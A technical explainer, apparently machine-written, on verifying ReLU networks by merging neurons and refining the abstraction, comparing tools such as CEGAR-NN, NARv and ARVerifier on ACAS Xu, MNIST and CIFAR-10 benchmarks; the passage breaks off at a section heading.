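# How redundancy, width, weight signs and training decide whether abstraction helps to verify a neural network

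## How a neural network is verified through a smaller one

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tried, and a network can handle a test input correctly but fail on a slightly altered copy of it. Proof matters most where a network steers or advises a machine that can hurt people. One widely used test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft on how to turn away from another aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACAS Xu is still among the benchmarks of the field's yearly competition.

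Proving a property of a neural network exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size, so researchers have looked for ways to verify a large network by working on a small one. One way is to merge neurons until the network is much smaller, following a rule which guarantees that a property proved on the small network also holds for the large one.

### Networks and queries

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) multiplies the values of the layer before by its incoming weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z): a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero. If Vᵢ holds the values of layer i, Wᵢ its incoming weights and Bᵢ its biases, then

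Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ),

and the output layer computes the same kind of sum without the ReLU. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, 300 hidden neurons in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, write a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩. N is the network. P is a set of linear constraints on the input, for instance that every coordinate lies within 0.1 of a reference point. Q is the bad outcome, written y > c, where y is the network's single output and c is a fixed threshold. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies P and whose output satisfies Q. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the input is a counterexample to the property being verified. If it proves no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and y ≤ c for every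 input that satisfies P.

A few extra neurons turn many complex questions into a check of a single output against a single threshold. For example, to check whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃ can ever happen, one adds the neurons t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), makes z = t₁ + t₂ the new output, and checks whether z can be positive. Questions of robustness, such as whether a small change to the input can alter the network's decision, reduce in the same way.

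### Why exact checking can take exponential time

The difficulty comes from the ReLU's kink at zero. A verifier usually starts by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum that enters each neuron, valid for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and outputs its sum unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it is easy to reason about because it is linear over the region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because the region may contain inputs on both sides of the kink. The same neuron can be stable for a small region and unstable for a larger one.

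Exact methods split an unstable neuron into two cases. In one, the sum is at most zero and the output is zero; in the other, the sum is at least zero and the output equals the sum. Stable neurons need no split. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that only unstable neurons need a binary variable when a verifier writes the query as a mixed-integer program. Once every unstable neuron is assigned a case, the network is linear and a linear program can solve the subproblem. With U unstable neurons, the worst case is 2ᵁ subproblems, or about a billion for 30 neurons. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses this count in its proof that case splitting reaches an exact answer.

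Verifiers seldom go through all the combinations, partly because many are contradictory, meaning that no input switches the neurons in that pattern. Branch and bound, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes as the state-of-the-art approach, quickly computes a bound on the output of each subproblem and splits the subproblem further only if the bound fails to rule out a violation. Better bounds leave fewer subproblems to check. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) removed as much as 96% of them on some instances by reusing constraints that the search produces anyway. Their code is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors and took first place in the 2026 competition, where the benchmarks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Marabou, the verifier used in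 much of the early work on merging, was not among the 2026 entrants. Even so, according to the survey *SoK* (2020), every complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches a definite answer if given enough time, takes exponential time in the worst case, and the underlying problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties.

Branch and bound already uses a kind of approximation. To compute bounds quickly, it replaces each unstable ReLU with a looser linear envelope while keeping the network's neurons and connections. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this dataflow abstraction and distinguishes it from structural abstraction, which changes the network itself. Merging neurons is a structural abstraction, and it can be combined with branch and bound because the back-end verifier, which checks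 the property on the smaller network, can be any sound verifier that returns counterexamples.

### The merge rule

A network N′ with the same inputs as N is an abstract network for N if N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x that satisfies P. If N′ never exceeds c on these inputs, neither does N, so an UNSAT answer for N′ also holds for N. An abstraction with this property is sound. If N′ does exceed c on one of these inputs, N may or may not exceed c.

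To keep the output from falling, one has to know whether increasing each neuron's value raises or lowers the output. Increasing an inc neuron can only raise the network's output, and increasing a dec neuron can only lower it. An ordinary neuron is often neither, because it feeds some later neurons that raise the output and others that lower it. Elboher and colleagues therefore begin with sign splitting, in which they copy such a neuron and divide its outgoing weights among the copies so that each copy is either inc or dec. The split network computes exactly the same function as N but can have up to four times as many hidden neurons.

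When two inc neurons of the same layer are merged, the new neuron's incoming weight from each neuron of the preceding layer is the larger of the two original weights. Its outgoing weight to each neuron of the following layer is the sum of the two original weights. Merging two dec neurons works the same way, except that the new neuron takes the smaller incoming weight. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, treat biases like incoming weights, taking the maximum for inc neurons and the minimum for dec neurons.

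The rule is sound because a merge cannot lower the network's output when the values coming from the preceding layer are all at least zero. Under that condition, raising a weight cannot lower the weighted sum, so the merged inc neuron has a value t at least as large as the values v₁ and v₂ of the neurons it replaces. An inc neuron in the next layer receives these values through positive weights w₁ and w₂, and t(w₁ + w₂) ≥ v₁w₁ + v₂w₂, so its value cannot fall. A dec neuron receives them through negative weights, so its value cannot rise. Both changes either raise the network's output or leave it the same. The argument for merging dec neurons is the same with the directions reversed. Since no single merge lowers the output, no sequence of merges does either.

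Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule on three inc neurons that receive two values, x₁ and x₂. Their incoming weights are (1, −2) for v₁, (4, −1) for v₂ and (2, −3) for v₃. The outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8, and that of v₃ is 4. To have definite numbers, let v₁ and v₂ have 4 each, so that

y = 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 4·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

At the input (1, 0) the three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and y = 28. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives a neuron with incoming weights (max(1, 4), max(−2, −1)) = (4, −1) and outgoing weight 8. Its value at (1, 0) is 4, and the output becomes 8·4 + 4·2 = 40. Merging v₃ into it as well leaves the incoming weights at (4, −1), raises the outgoing weight to 12, and brings the output to 48. Any other division of the 8 would change the original's 28 but not the 40 or the 48. Other pairs give other results:

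| Neurons merged | Neurons left | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 28 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 2 | 32 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 2 | 36 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 2 | 40 |
| all three | 1 | 48 |

Merging any pair saves one neuron, but the error ranges from 4 to 12 depending on the pair. Elboher and colleagues therefore compute the largest gap between corresponding incoming weights for each pair and merge the pair for which it is smallest. Here the largest gap is 1 for v₁ and v₃, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 3 for v₁ and v₂, so their method merges v₁ and v₃.

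The rule needs both of its conditions. Without non-negative inputs it can fail. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1, the three original neurons have the values 2, 1 and 3 and y = 24, while the fully merged network gives 12·1 = 12, which is below the original. From the second hidden layer onwards, the inputs are always non-negative because they are outputs of ReLUs. The first hidden layer receives the raw inputs, which may be negative. If the region sets a lower bound on each input, subtracting that bound from the input and adding the matching constant to the biases makes the inputs non-negative without changing the function.

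Merging an inc neuron with a dec neuron breaks the rule in a different way. For x ≥ 0, an inc neuron with value 2x and outgoing weight 1 and a dec neuron with value x and outgoing weight −1 together give the output 2x − x = x. The merged neuron has outgoing weight 1 − 1 = 0, so the output drops to 0 whatever its incoming weight. The merged neuron's value would have to be at least as high as the inc neuron's and no higher than the dec neuron's, and one value can rarely satisfy both conditions.

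Some sound ways to shrink a network avoid some of these limits. Liu and colleagues add an operation they call freezing, which replaces an inc neuron with its upper bound over the region, or a dec neuron with its lower bound, and then folds that constant into the biases of the next layer. In their worked example, the original output is 5. Merging two neurons raises it to 15, while freezing one of the same two raises it to only 7. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the verifier CORA instead merges neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the biases wide enough to cover the error, so that the true values of the next layer always lie within the computed intervals. This works whether a neuron is inc or dec, but every interval makes the result somewhat looser.

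### The loop

An abstract network that is too crude produces false alarms, so Elboher and colleagues put the merge rule inside a loop. This method, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, comes from the verification of ordinary hardware and software.

1. Merge neurons of N to obtain a first abstract network N′.
2. Run the back-end verifier on ⟨N′, P, Q⟩. If the answer is UNSAT, stop: the property holds for N.
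3. If the answer is SAT, evaluate N on the counterexample. If N violates the property there too, stop: the property is false.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, an input that violates the property on the abstract network but not on the original. Refine N′ by splitting a merged neuron, and return to step 2.

Step 3 costs almost nothing, since it takes one evaluation of the original network. Nearly all the time goes into step 2.

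The three-neuron example goes through the whole loop if x₁ and x₂ range over [0, 1] and the property is y ≤ 38. The fully merged network reaches 48 at (1, 0), so the verifier reports a violation. The original network gives 28 there, so the counterexample is spurious. To choose what to split, Elboher and colleagues compare each original neuron with the merged one and multiply the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in value at the counterexample. The largest product for each neuron is 3·3 = 9 for v₁, 2·2 = 4 for v₃ and 0 for v₂, so v₁ is split from the group. The refined network has two neurons instead of three and computes 4·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 8·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). Its largest value on the region is 36, again at (1, 0), so the second verification returns UNSAT, which proves the property.

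The initial merging can run to saturation, which means until no two neurons of the same type remain in any layer. With the four classes that Elboher and colleagues use (inc or dec, with all outgoing weights positive or all negative), this leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 for an ACAS Xu network. Merging can instead stop as soon as the abstract network violates the property on one of a set of inputs sampled from the region. Elboher and colleagues expected stopping early to be faster, but on ACAS Xu saturation was almost always faster, perhaps because Marabou verified the very coarse networks so quickly that a few extra rounds of refinement added little time.

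Refinement must end, because all merging happens before the first split and each split undoes part of it. An ACAS Xu network has at most 1,200 hidden neurons after sign splitting, so starting from 24 merged neurons, there are at most 1,176 splits. If the loop uses them all, it reaches the sign-split copy of N, which computes the same function as N and so cannot produce a spurious counterexample. The loop then ends with a correct answer, provided that the back-end verifier terminates. An implementation can also verify N directly at that point, which avoids the extra neurons that sign splitting creates.

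The order of splits matters because the same merges can produce different abstract networks when done in a different order. Suppose neurons a and b in one layer feed p and q in the next, with weight 1 from a to p and from b to q and weight 0 otherwise. If p and q are merged first, a and b each have an edge of weight 1 to the merged neuron, and merging a with b adds these weights to give 2. If a and b are merged first, the merged neuron has an edge of weight 1 to each of p and q, and merging p with q takes the maximum, which is 1. Liu and colleagues showed that undoing merges in an arbitrary order can therefore lose soundness, and they allow a split only if no remaining merge depends on the one it reverses. These dependencies never form a cycle, so some split is always available and the loop still terminates.

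Each round also adds work, because a plain back-end verifier starts from scratch on the refined network. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, changed Marabou to reuse conclusions from earlier rounds. If no violation exists with a merged inc neuron switched on, then under certain conditions none exists with both of its parts switched on. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, this reduced timeouts from 125 to 102, though the bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time. The gain is modest and depends on access to the verifier's internals.

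### When the loop stops early

The refinement loop always terminates, but it can check several smaller networks that don't settle the property before it returns to the original network. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one input between 20 and 21, two hidden neurons with incoming weights 10 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4, and an output threshold of 800. The original network's largest output is 714, so the property holds. Merging the two neurons gives one with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 7. At input 20, the merged network outputs 1,400, which is above the threshold, while the original outputs 680. The only possible refinement restores the original network, so the whole process takes longer than checking the original directly.

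Whether the proof succeeds depends on the threshold as much as on the merge. The merged network never exceeds 1,470, so a single neuron would have been enough for a threshold of 1,500. Cohen and colleagues therefore raise the threshold. If the merged network N′ exceeds the original N by at least d everywhere on the region, then proving N′(x) ≤ c + d proves N(x) ≤ c. In their example d is at least 686, so the threshold rises to 1,486 and the merged network passes. However, they get 686 from the original network's largest output, which already answers the query. The method helps only when d can be estimated with less computation than finding that output.

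A network with fewer neurons is not always easier to verify. For example, if two inputs each range from 1 to 2, inc neurons with incoming weights (1, −3) and (−3, −1) are both always off. Merging them produces a neuron with weights (1, −1), which is unstable because its weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1. A verifier could have deleted both original neurons without changing the network's output, but after the merge it has a case to split.

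Whether the loop stops while the abstract network is still small depends on the query and on the network's weights. A threshold far above the original network's largest output allows cruder merging. Each layer also needs enough neurons of the same type, with similar enough incoming weights, that merging removes more neurons than sign splitting added and raises the output by less than the distance to the threshold.

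## Which networks have shrunk under abstraction, and by how much

Merge-and-refine tools have settled queries on abstract networks ranging from a third of the original network's size to almost three times its size. Both extremes come from the same tool on the same 45 ACAS Xu networks. Size is also a poor predictor of verification speed, which rose in some experiments although the network had grown and fell in others although it had shrunk.

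Four measures of success are in use, and they can give conflicting results. The initial size ratio is the number of hidden neurons in the first abstract network divided by the number in the original. It depends mostly on when the tool stops merging neurons. A tool that merges as many neurons as it can leaves at most 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network, a ratio of 0.08, whether or not that network is precise enough to prove anything. The final size ratio is the same fraction for the network on which the verifier settles the query. It includes every neuron that refinement has put back, and it exists only for queries that the tool finishes.

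The number of refinements indicates how much of the merging the tool had to undo. Users care about how the total time compares with running the back-end verifier alone, and this depends on the back-end as well as the abstraction. In the two-neuron example with the threshold of 800, one refinement raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1, and verification takes longer than checking the original network directly.

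### ACAS Xu: from 104 neurons to 887

Elboher and colleagues ran CEGAR-NN, their implementation of the loop, on top of Marabou with a limit of 20 hours per query. They counted inputs and outputs as well as hidden neurons, so an ACAS Xu network has 310 nodes by their count. Their experiments produced three different averages for the final network size.

| Queries | Average final size | Ratio to 310 | Solved with abstraction | Solved by Marabou alone |
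|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of merging strategies, saturation runs that finished | 268.8 | 0.87 | not compared | not compared |
| Two properties on each of 45 networks | 385 | 1.24 | 58 of 90 | 35 of 90 |
| Robustness at radius 0.1, 20 points per network | 104.4 | 0.34 | 805 of 900 | 893 of 900 |

On the 90 queries with two properties, the abstract networks ended up about a quarter larger than the originals, yet the median time on queries that both versions solved fell from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original neurons were still merged when the query was settled. Another likely reason is that sign splitting gives all copies of a neuron the same incoming weights, so copies unaffected by merging switch on and off together and raise the neuron count without adding many new cases to check.

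On the robustness queries, by contrast, the networks shrank by two thirds and the median time fell from 15.07 seconds to 0.026, but abstraction solved 88 fewer queries than Marabou alone. These times exclude the time to build the abstract networks, which may no longer be negligible next to 0.026 seconds. The average size leaves out the 95 queries that the tool did not finish, which are probably the ones where refinement went furthest. Even if all 95 had grown to the full sign-split size of 1,210 nodes, the average over all 900 would be about 221, still well below the original 310.

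Elboher and colleagues' choice of queries helps explain this result. They picked input points where the network's preferred advisory scored much better than the runner-up, and checked whether the runner-up could overtake it anywhere within the radius. A wide gap can let even a crude abstract network pass.

Liu and colleagues later compared CEGAR-NN with their own tool, NARv, on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each of four radii. Both tools used Marabou, with a one-hour limit. The sizes below count only hidden neurons, of which the original network has 300, and are averaged over the queries that each tool solved. The number of solved queries is in brackets.

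| Radius | NARv | CEGAR-NN, merging stopped early | CEGAR-NN, merging to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 271 (888) | 860 (892) | 828 (884) |
| 0.02 | 210 (881) | 882 (815) | 824 (731) |
| 0.03 | 212 (893) | 887 (497) | 784 (368) |
| 0.04 | 229 (886) | 884 (327) | 684 (233) |

NARv's final networks were 10% to 30% smaller than the originals, while CEGAR-NN's were two to three times the original size. CEGAR-NN's networks had at least 684 hidden neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the 104.4 nodes that Elboher and colleagues measured for the same tool. The ten input and output nodes are far too few to explain the difference.

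Liu and colleagues blame the sign splitting, which at most doubles the hidden neurons in NARv and can quadruple them in CEGAR-NN. Measured against the split networks, CEGAR-NN ended with 57% to 74% of a possible 1,200 neurons and NARv with 35% to 45% of a possible 600. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because NARv can also freeze neurons and chooses its merges from bounds computed over the input region, whereas CEGAR-NN chooses them from the weights alone. Splitting also cannot explain the gap between the two measurements of CEGAR-NN, which splits neurons the same way in both.

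The queries are the more likely cause. At radius 0.1, CEGAR-NN solved 805 queries, half of them with at most 0.026 seconds of solving time each. At radius 0.04, in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the saturation version solved only 233 queries within an hour each. A proof for radius 0.1 also covers radius 0.04 around the same point, so the smaller regions should have made the proofs easier. Unless many of the fast answers were genuine counterexamples, either Liu and colleagues used harder queries, perhaps with narrower gaps between the scores, or the tool behaved differently in their experiment. They also checked a stricter property, that the network's decision stays the same, whereas Elboher and colleagues compared the winner only with the runner-up.

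Averaging over only the solved queries also distorts the results. In the saturation version of CEGAR-NN, the average final size falls from 828 to 684 as the radius grows, but the number of solved queries falls from 884 to 233. The queries still in the average are probably those the tool settled early, before refinement had put many neurons back, so the smaller average does not necessarily show better abstraction.

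The two experiments also gave different results on when to stop merging. Elboher and colleagues found that merging to saturation was almost always faster, but Liu and colleagues found that stopping early was faster on average at every radius, for instance 629 seconds against 1,373 at radius 0.01. This fits the same explanation. Starting from a very coarse network saves time if such a network is often enough, but if the query needs some 800 neurons in the end, a run that starts from 24 has to go through almost 800 splits.

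This part of the NARv experiments did not include a comparison with Marabou on its own. NARv was 12 to 28 times as fast as CEGAR-NN on these queries, but this does not show that either tool beat plain verification. Smaller networks did not always lead to more solved queries either. At radius 0.01, CEGAR-NN solved four more queries than NARv, although its networks were three times as large.

### The same network at different radii

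Liu and colleagues timed the back-ends alone on two larger networks. One classifies MNIST's 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The other classifies the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and has 3,072 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They checked robustness to changes of up to the given radius in each pixel, using Marabou and Planet, another complete verifier, with a ten-hour limit. For MNIST, the average times in seconds were as follows, with the number of queries solved out of 25 in brackets.

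| Radius | Marabou alone | Marabou with NARv | Planet alone | Planet with NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 (25) | 100 (25) | 366 (25) | 119 (25) |
| 0.03 | 7,085 (22) | 972 (25) | 1,182 (25) | 260 (25) |
| 0.04 | 17,063 (15) | 2,458 (25) | 1,143 (25) | 454 (25) |
| 0.05 | 28,465 (7) | 8,057 (20) | 1,276 (25) | 586 (25) |

On one network, NARv made Marabou 65% slower at radius 0.02 but cut its average time by 86% at radius 0.03. The network's weights and redundancy were the same in both cases, but the query was more than a hundred times harder for Marabou at the larger radius. Liu and colleagues concede that abstraction may not help when a query is very easy.

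Difficulty also depends on the back-end. At radius 0.02, NARv slowed Marabou down but made Planet three times as fast, because Planet alone took six times as long as Marabou alone. The Planet results are the clearest evidence of a speed-up in these experiments. NARv cut Planet's average time by 54% to 78%, and the averages contain no timeouts because Planet solved all 25 queries at every radius with and without NARv.

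The CIFAR-10 queries were harder. Marabou alone solved 16 of 48 and Planet alone solved one. With NARv, they solved 34 and 21. At each of the radii 0.003 and 0.004, Marabou solved none of the 12 queries alone and seven with NARv. Liu and colleagues seem to have counted each timeout as ten hours. If so, the seven solved queries took about six or seven minutes each on average, and the other five timed out. Two of the Planet averages are too low to fit this method, so some of those runs must have ended in another way. An average saving of 58% therefore combines queries that the abstract network settled quickly with queries for which refinement did not finish in ten hours.

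Liu and colleagues report times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and sizes for ACAS Xu, so they do not give both the final size and the time compared with the back-end alone for any network.

### Initial sizes in deeper networks

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025), by Liu, Dong and colleagues (led by a different Liu), closes some of that gap. It tests a newer tool, ARVerifier, which splits neurons as NARv does, at most doubling their number. ARVerifier chooses which pair to merge based on how far the neurons' value ranges overlap, how much their values differ on sample inputs and how much their incoming weights differ. It prioritizes merges in later layers, because an error introduced early can grow as it passes through the rest of the network.

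CEGAR-NN and NARv test the abstract network on random samples to decide when to stop merging. ARVerifier takes its samples from projected gradient descent, an attack that changes an input step by step to bring the network closer to an error, so the samples lie nearer to the decision boundary. When Liu, Dong and colleagues replaced the attack with random sampling and changed nothing else, most queries on the larger networks took longer.

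The average size was measured after the initial merging, before any refinement, for three MNIST networks with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons, and for ACAS Xu.

| Network | Original hidden neurons | Radius | ARVerifier | NARv | CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | various properties | 267 | 274 | 986 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 0.02 | 560 | 533 | 1,834 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 0.05 | 490 | 463 | 1,743 |
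| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 0.02 | 998 | 1,132 | 2,453 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 0.05 | 987 | 965 | 2,489 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 0.02 | 1,484 | 1,684 | 4,962 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 0.05 | 1,473 | 1,379 | 4,627 |

These numbers must count only hidden neurons, possibly plus an output neuron or so, since an MNIST network has 784 inputs and several entries are smaller than that. If so, ARVerifier starts with a network larger than the original in one of the six MNIST rows, NARv in three and CEGAR-NN in all six.

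On the MNIST networks, ARVerifier's initial ratio of abstract to original network size is 1.09 in one row and 0.96 or 0.97 in the other five. Sign splitting can double the network, and merging then removes roughly half of the neurons, so the abstract network is about as large as the original. Refinement can only add neurons, so the networks on which ARVerifier settled these queries were on average no smaller than the initial abstractions. A reduction in the number of neurons therefore hardly explains why verification was faster on some of them.

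A smaller initial network did not always lead to more solved queries. On the six-layer network at radius 0.05, NARv started with fewer neurons than ARVerifier (1,379 against 1,473) but solved fewer queries (12 against 15). Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute such cases to poorly placed merges that take many refinements to repair, but they report no refinement counts. The initial networks also tended to be smaller at the larger radius, where the queries were harder. This is puzzling, and another reason not to treat the initial ratio as a sign of success.

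The ACAS Xu row, which covers 186 checks of the standard ACAS Xu safety properties, adds to the evidence that the queries matter. NARv's initial networks average 274 neurons on these checks, more than the 210 to 271 it ended with on Liu and colleagues' queries about robustness around selected points. Refinement never removes neurons, so the difference must come from the queries or the settings.

### Time against faster back-ends

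Liu, Dong and colleagues ran ARVerifier with the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and Verinet as back-ends. Each query had a limit of 30 minutes. The table gives average times in seconds, first for the back-end alone and then with ARVerifier.

| Queries | α,β-CROWN | Verinet | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.9 / 9.5 | 6.2 / 10.8 | 147 / 126 |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 | 0.39 / 2.2 | 0.15 / 3.2 | 35 / 59 |
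| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 | 0.31 / 3.3 | 1.5 / 5.7 | 720 / 523 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 | 1.3 / 5.4 | 76 / 50 | 279 / 241 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 | 497 / 421 | 1,024 / 896 | 1,435 / 1,310 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 | 77 / 52 | 290 / 176 | 997 / 884 |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 | 941 / 838 | 1,094 / 845 | 1,594 / 1,454 |

With α,β-CROWN, abstraction increased verification time on ACAS Xu, on the two-layer network and on the four-layer network at the smaller radius, but reduced it on the harder cases. The point at which abstraction starts to save time depends on the back-end. On the four-layer network at radius 0.02, ARVerifier made α,β-CROWN about four times slower but cut Verinet's time by a third.

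Whether ARVerifier was faster depended less on depth and radius than on whether the back-end could solve every query alone. ARVerifier was slower in the 8 of 21 comparisons where the back-end did so, and faster in the other 13, where the back-end left at least one query unsolved.

Over all 336 queries, ARVerifier reduced the total time by 11.61% for α,β-CROWN, 18.70% for Verinet and 12.20% for Marabou. These figures appear to count every timeout as the full 1,800 seconds. Under that count, α,β-CROWN alone spent about 3,400 seconds on the 316 queries it solved, and with ARVerifier it spent about 11,400 seconds on 323. The entire reduction therefore comes from having seven fewer timeouts. The seven extra answers are useful, but the percentage would change with the time limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran the tools with default settings, and they remark that α,β-CROWN needs manual tuning for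 each size of network for best performance.

Their comparison with the older tools used Verinet as the back-end for all three. Verinet alone took 63,279 seconds in total. NARv took 65,152 seconds, 3% longer, but solved four more queries. CEGAR-NN took 96,826 seconds, 53% longer, and solved one fewer than Verinet alone. Both tools had clearly beaten Marabou in their own developers' experiments, but neither saved time with this back-end.

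ARVerifier took less total time than both NARv and CEGAR-NN, but its published 26.64% gain over NARv is inflated because the paper divides the time saved by ARVerifier's own total. The gain is 21% when divided by NARv's total. The paper uses this second method for CEGAR-NN, dividing by CEGAR-NN's total to get 46.87%.

Back-end verifiers have improved a lot. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Marabou solved 7 of 25 MNIST queries at radius 0.05, with up to ten hours for each. In experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues, on a network with the same layer sizes and at the same radius, Marabou solved 20 of 25 in at most 30 minutes each, and α,β-CROWN solved all 25 in a third of a second on average. The images, machines and versions of Marabou may differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the large savings that NARv achieved with Marabou on small MNIST networks are now mostly of historical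 interest, because a current verifier can handle these networks without abstraction.

### Fewer refinements, and other architectures

The number of refinements is the least documented of the four measures. Network sizes sometimes give a lower bound, because each split adds one neuron. CEGAR-NN's saturated ACAS Xu networks start with at most 24 hidden neurons, so an average final size of 684 to 828 implies an average of at least 660 to 804 splits per query. The number of verification calls can be smaller, since one spurious counterexample can lead to several splits before the verifier runs again.

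Cohen and colleagues developed CEGARETTE to reduce the number of refinement steps by adding their raised output threshold to CEGAR-NN. They report that, on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks with Marabou as the back-end, it needed far fewer refinement steps than CEGAR-NN and solved significantly more queries within the time limit. In their two-neuron example, the raised threshold cuts refinements from one to zero and keeps the final ratio at 0.5.

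CEGARETTE's results therefore support the explanation that CEGAR-NN's final ratios were poor because its threshold did not account for how much each merge had raised the output. This would have produced many spurious counterexamples and led the loop to restore neurons it could have left merged. The results do not show whether the method would help NARv or ARVerifier, which start with more accurate networks, or a back-end faster than Marabou.

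The experiments with CEGAR-NN, NARv and ARVerifier used only fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every value from the preceding layer. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same small set of weights at many positions. One can rewrite it as an equivalent fully connected network and merge neurons there, but this makes no use of the repeated weights. Liu and colleagues say that concurrent work by Ostrovsky and others in 2022 showed that an abstraction built around the convolutional structure is feasible, but they considered recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back as inputs, an open problem.

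### What these benchmarks cannot show

Comparing the benchmark results by network does not show that some kinds of network shrink more than others, because too many other things change at the same time.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Hidden layers | Width | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 | 50 | safety properties, or robustness at radius 0.01 to 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 6 | 100 | robustness at radius 0.001 to 0.004 |
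| MNIST | 784 | 2, 4 or 6 | 256 | robustness at radius 0.02 to 0.05 |

Each of the three widths occurs in only one data set, so the effect of width can't be separated from other differences between the data sets. ARVerifier's initial ratio is 0.89 at width 50 (ACAS Xu) and between 0.96 and 1.09 at width 256 (MNIST). Wider networks may merge less well, but the number of inputs could also explain the difference, since the ACAS Xu networks have five and the MNIST networks have 784. A merge in the first hidden layer takes the larger or smaller weight for each input separately, so with more inputs there are more places where the merged neuron can overshoot. The properties also differ, as do the distances between the threshold and the networks' real outputs.

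Depth is the only network feature that any of these experiments varies at a fixed width, using the three MNIST networks. At radius 0.05, ARVerifier's initial ratio is 0.96 for all three, so the extra layers hardly affected the initial merging. They did make the queries much harder. ARVerifier and Verinet together solved 25, 16 and 15 of the 25 queries, from the shallowest network to the deepest. Without final sizes, it is unknown whether the deeper networks needed more refinement or whether each verification took longer. The sample is also small, at 25 images per radius.

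None of the experiments with these three tools varies the training. The developers took trained networks from existing benchmark collections, so if neurons merge better in one network than in another, the cause could be the network's shape or its training. Separating the two effects would take networks of several widths trained identically on the same data, queries matched for difficulty, and a strong back-end timed with and without abstraction.

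## How the signs of the weights limit merging

Sign splitting can double or quadruple the size of a network before CEGAR-NN, NARv or ARVerifier merges anything. The growth depends on the signs of the network's weights and on the query, and it can be calculated without running a verifier.

### Splitting a neuron by its effect on the output

Elboher and colleagues split neurons in two steps. First they replace each hidden neuron with a pos copy, which keeps only the positive outgoing weights, and a neg copy, which keeps only the negative ones. Both copies keep every incoming weight and the bias, so they always have the same value as the original neuron. Each neuron in the next layer is connected to exactly one of the copies, with the original weight.

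Then they work backwards through the network from the output, which is inc by definition. They split each pos copy that feeds both inc and dec neurons into an inc copy that feeds only the inc neurons and a dec copy that feeds only the dec neurons. For neg copies the labels are reversed, because a negative weight turns an increase into a decrease. One original neuron can therefore become four.

Liu and colleagues need only one backward pass and at most two copies of each neuron. They label each inc neuron v with s(v) = +1 and each dec neuron with s(v) = −1, then multiply each outgoing weight by the label of the neuron it leads to. Weights with a positive product go to an inc copy, and those with a negative product go to a dec copy.

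In one example, a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 to an inc neuron, 4 to a dec neuron and −1 to another inc neuron. Multiplying each weight by 1 if its target is inc and by −1 if its target is dec gives 2, −4 and −1. The neuron's inc copy therefore keeps the weight 2, and its dec copy keeps 4 and −1. The four-class method splits the same neuron into three, because it puts the 4 and the −1 in separate dec copies.

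Soundness does not require this separation. The two dec copies have identical incoming weights, so merging them would not change the output, but CEGAR-NN keeps both because its rule forbids merging a pos neuron with a neg one. With two classes, merging to saturation leaves at most two neurons per hidden layer instead of four, or 12 instead of 24 for an ACAS Xu network.

### When no neuron needs splitting

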